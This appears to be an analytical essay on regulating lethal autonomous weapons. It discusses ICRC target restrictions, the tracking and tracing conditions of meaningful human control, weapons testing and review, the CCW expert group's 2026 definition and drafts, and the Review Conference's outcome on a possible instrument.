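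The ICRC still holds most of these views. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

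A bus's status as a military target can depend on who is inside, which its shape does not show. Philosophers would call this status extrinsic, because it can change while the bus itself stays the same. A camera can recognise a tank from its shape, so restricting weapons to targets such as tanks makes their choice of target depend less on facts they cannot detect. This restriction does not protect people living next to a tank, so the Red Cross's limits on area and duration are also needed.

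The ban on targeting people would cover a sentry gun in automatic mode even on an empty border strip. Velez-Green would presumably object that during an invasion everyone on the strip is a soldier. But some of those soldiers will be wounded or trying to surrender, and a fence does not keep them out. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of unlawful killings. It also fears that police forces would acquire such weapons, and that armed groups would modify or misuse them. Both fears are about weapons leaving the place they were approved for. A ban that applies everywhere addresses this better than a limit on location, though it also rules out the least harmful uses of the gun.

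### Meaningful human control

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began to argue that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. Diplomats took up the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if they decide on it in a way that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

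Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. It meets the tracing condition if its behaviour can be traced back to at least one designer or user who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

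Neither condition requires a person to press a button. An operator who approves every alarm out of habit does little to make a gun respond to reasons. A weapon that nobody can recall might still meet both conditions if it reliably stopped its attack whenever its users would have wanted it to.

Tracking concerns what a system would do if the facts were different. The buried mine behind its fence would explode under a farmer as well as a soldier, so it does not respond to the officer's reason for laying it, which was to kill enemy soldiers. It does meet the tracing condition, because the officer knows what a mine does and that he will have to answer for it. A drone that had learned to avoid civilians by some method nobody understood might meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. If soldiers inspect the fence every day and dig up the mine when they find a hole, the mine, the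 fence and the patrol together respond to the officer's reason, although the mine alone does not.

It is less clear whose reasons count. If a commander wants to kill villagers and the gun does exactly what he intends, it responds to his reasons but not to any good moral reason. The commander is to blame whether or not the gun is said to be under meaningful human control. Saying it is not sounds odd, but if it is, such control does not protect against a war criminal.

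### When conditions change after launch

Suppose a drone is flying toward a tank when a school bus stops beside the target. The tracking condition requires that the attack can still be changed. The drone could detect the bus and turn away by itself, which requires good software, or an operator could see the bus and call the drone off, which requires a working link to the drone.

Armies often rely on a short flight instead. If the drone arrives 36 seconds after somebody marks the tank, a bus is unlikely to turn up in that time, but the short flight does not make the drone respond if one does. Limits on area and duration all work by making new events less likely, so their value depends on how fast a place changes. Much more can change in 36 seconds at a busy crossroads than in the open sea.

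Tracing requires someone to understand, before launch, how the weapon will behave in conditions that may arise later. That person need only know that traffic uses the road and that the drone ignores traffic, without foreseeing the particular bus. This knowledge can be divided among different people, as it was when the Tornado was lost in 2003. Engineers knew how broadly the Patriot's computer defined a missile, and other people knew which aircraft were coming home that night. The British inquiry does not describe anyone who combined these facts in time.

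A software update can also break the connection, because the officer who understood last month's version may not understand the new one. For the same reason, a weapon that rewrites its own rules during a mission is hard to reconcile with tracing, even if the new rules are better.

### From control to command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that "control" is the wrong model for armies because it assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who manages it in detail. As machines become more capable, people move from controlling them to commanding them.

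Hepworth and colleagues draw on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted as its overall philosophy of command. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the outcome she wants and how much risk she accepts, and her subordinates decide how to achieve it. In the Australian doctrine they use, control covers carrying out orders, while command also includes responsibility, authority, leadership and accountability.

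This model suits a contested environment because it was designed for subordinates who may lose touch with headquarters. In Australian doctrine, it also bases trust on competence in an assigned task, so a commander who trusts a gun on the border strip has no reason yet to trust it in a town.

But the criticism of "control" applies better to remote control than to the account of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who do not require anybody to manage the machine in detail. And mission command works partly because subordinates answer for what they do. Australian doctrine describes initiative as a duty. A court can try a lieutenant who stretches her orders and shells a school, but it cannot try a drone, so all the responsibility for a drone's strike falls on people who were not there. That is a reason to give a machine narrower orders than a lieutenant would get, at least where civilians may be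 present. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command, because it depends on the machine's abilities and role.

### Testing and reviewing a weapon for a particular place

Under international law, a weapon's legality can already depend on the circumstances of its use. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Lundgren and Wood also cite the protocol's Article 51, which prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

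A drone that searches for large engines by their heat and dives into the hottest one would hit warships in a stretch of sea that the navy has closed to civilian ships, but in a town it would hit buses and bakeries. If a reviewer marked it only as "lawful", that would mislead the next commander, and marking it "unlawful" would forbid a use that might break no rule. A useful review has to state the area, traffic and time for which the approval holds.

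These conditions also determine how much testing a weapon needs. If it makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. The gun above the street would need an error rate of about one in a million, so testers would have to observe about three million encounters with harmless people without an error. On the strip, the army instead needs evidence that the fence works.

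The 2023 text of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, now due for revision, requires testers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. If engineers later change the software, they must test again to confirm that critical safety features still work. A weapon that has changed through machine learning may have to go through the whole process again.

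Under the directive, a weapon's surroundings also affect who must approve it. Most autonomous weapons need a review by senior officials before development and another before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target only equipment. But the directive binds only the department, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need.

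If a weapon reaches the front before its test results do, commanders must decide how to use it without them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva, warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they test and evaluate it. Ukraine's developers also retrain their software on new footage from the front, and each retraining or new Russian decoy could make earlier test results out of date.

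### Whether a legal definition should mention the environment

If legality depends on place, perhaps the definition of an autonomous weapon should too. A definition without reference to place puts a ship's missile-defence gun in the same class as a gun above a busy street. A government that wants to keep its missile-defence guns may then oppose any strict rule for the class. A definition limited to weapons that operate where civilians may be present would focus the law on the dangerous cases.

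But soldiers can move a weapon in an afternoon. They can also change a limit in its software, such as a map of where it may fire, without visibly changing the weapon. An inspector in a warehouse could examine a gun's sensors and, if its owners allowed it, its program, but she could not tell where the army intends to put it. A government could build a thousand guns, declare them all for use on an empty border, and send them to a city when war began.

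Lundgren and Wood add that a basic definition should not depend on how somebody uses a weapon. They criticise Taddeo and Blanchard for defining autonomous weapons as systems deployed for the purpose of using force. By that definition, a drone carrying missiles would stop being an autonomous weapon on a reconnaissance flight and become one again if its supervisors switched it to attack mid-flight. The same objection applies to a definition that depends on place, since a sentry gun would become an autonomous weapon when somebody moved it from the border to the village. Rules about making, storing and exporting weapons also have to apply before anybody has chosen where to use them.

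These objections are convincing, but they concern only the definition. The definition determines which weapons a law covers, and other articles can limit where armies may use them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states have been discussing autonomous weapons, already does this for mines. Its protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, defines an anti-personnel mine without mentioning where it is used. It then restricts mines that stay active indefinitely to marked and fenced areas that soldiers monitor, and requires armies to clear the mines before abandoning the area.

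Many governments thought those rules too weak, and in 1997 they agreed on a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines everywhere. The history of mines therefore supports keeping place out of the definition, but it shows that governments may not trust armies to maintain the fences. The Red Cross proposal for autonomous weapons combines the two approaches. It would ban those that target people and limit where and when the rest could operate.

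The expert group working under the Convention settled on a definition in September 2026. According to Lundgren and Wood, it covers any system that can find, choose and attack a target by itself "in a way that results in loss of life". In a United Nations transcript of the last day of talks, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or main function but did not adopt them. He adds that a weapon remains within the definition if its users choose only a category of target and the weapon picks out the individual objects. He distinguishes this from a case where the users have identified a particular formation themselves.

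Lundgren and Wood still find the definition too broad. A system that shoots down missiles is capable of killing people, because debris may fall on a town. Whether the debris kills anyone depends on what is below, but the definition does not mention location. It would cover a gun that has only ever fired over the ocean, because the gun could kill people if it fired over a city. This breadth may be an advantage for a law that has to cover weapons before anyone moves them.

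### The negotiators' wording on context, area and duration

The Convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They set up the expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to draft elements of a possible "instrument", a word that leaves open whether the result would be binding.

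GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), would prohibit the use of these weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve this. States should restrict the scale of an operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". They should also keep each weapon inside a set perimeter and let it attack only military objects. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should deactivate or destroy itself.

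This wording covers the right variables but sets no values for them, so a perimeter could surround a single hill or an entire province. "Context-appropriate" is also vague. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair himself asked which contextual factors should determine how much control people need and when. Germany's answer, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, is that it depends on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. The sentry guns, Patriots and Ukrainian drones suggest more specific factors, such as how many civilians are nearby, how quickly the scene changes, how likely the link is to fail and how much time an operator has to decide.

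The December draft was also less specific about testing than the American directive. It called for evaluation that included realistic simulations of use in operational environments, but did not mention opponents who adapt.

Three more drafts followed between June and September 2026, according to a document list from UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, so the December wording is not what states finally agreed. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected in January that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By July a similar requirement was back in the draft, but the restriction to military targets was gone. The ICRC urged states to keep the requirement and restore the restriction.

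The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, shows how the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, sought compromises. He deleted a paragraph about manufacturing and related matters because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing duties. He also replaced a demand that states ensure an understanding of these weapons with a demand that the weapons be understandable. Switzerland called the result a minimum basis for going further.

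More changes followed in the last hours. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of key safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. The group then adopted its report by consensus. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Robert in den Bosch said that the agreed elements still specify how people are to exercise control and judgement. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

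### Two more years of talks

The report went to the Convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans proposed before the conference. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

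Support for a treaty looked strong, though the published totals measure different things. In September, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 130 states that had at some time supported a binding instrument in general, and 76 that would negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Seventy of the 76 were members of the Convention, a majority of its membership. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or, as Jurist puts it, were at least open to negotiating one.

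The talks required consensus, so a majority was not enough. On the Monday, Russia objected to the agenda. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises press reports that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces changes to the wording through the final night. By Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", which would have been a treaty, but this was later changed to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected these words too, and they were gone by half past three.

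The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who favours a treaty, points out that Russia and the United States can each still veto one.

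### The reasons for and against a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a treaty. These states argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. Austria told the September meeting that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way, which could undermine it. Austria also thought the technology was advancing too fast for another round of discussion without a clear aim.

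Russia replied that international humanitarian law already applies in full to these weapons, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and accepted that people must control them, but wanted each state to choose how. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

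Turkey gave the most detailed legal reasons. Its delegate said on the last day of the September talks that the text must not create new obligations, and noted that Turkey is not a party to the first Additional Protocol. The delegate also said that references to human control should not mean constant, direct control at every stage, and that nothing in the text should restrict legitimate research or oblige states to share source code or training data.

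Russia is right that existing law applies. An officer who puts a sentry gun beside a village may already be committing a crime, regardless of what diplomats decide. But the law does not specify how large a search area may be, how long a weapon may look for targets or what its owners must have tested. If each state decides these questions for itself, an army under pressure can widen the area or lengthen the search without breaking any agreed rule. Russia also claims that autonomous weapons reduce harm. That might be true of a missile that strikes only radars but not of a drone that has to classify minivans in a town, so the claim is a better argument for rules that depend on where a weapon is used than for having none.

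Turkey's point about direct control is sound too, since neither tracking nor tracing requires it. Its point about source code is harder to reconcile with effective rules. If a limit on area exists only in the weapon's software, other states must either inspect the program or trust the owner. They could more easily verify a rule about visible features, such as whether a weapon carries explosives and a camera but no radio receiver, although those features would not show what its software was programmed to detect.

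Løvold thinks that states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the Convention, as opponents of anti-personnel mines did in 1997. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent. It could set numerical limits on the area and duration of a weapon's operation, because it would not need the agreement of states that oppose such limits. But neither Russia nor the United States joined the mine ban, and they would be unlikely to join this treaty either.
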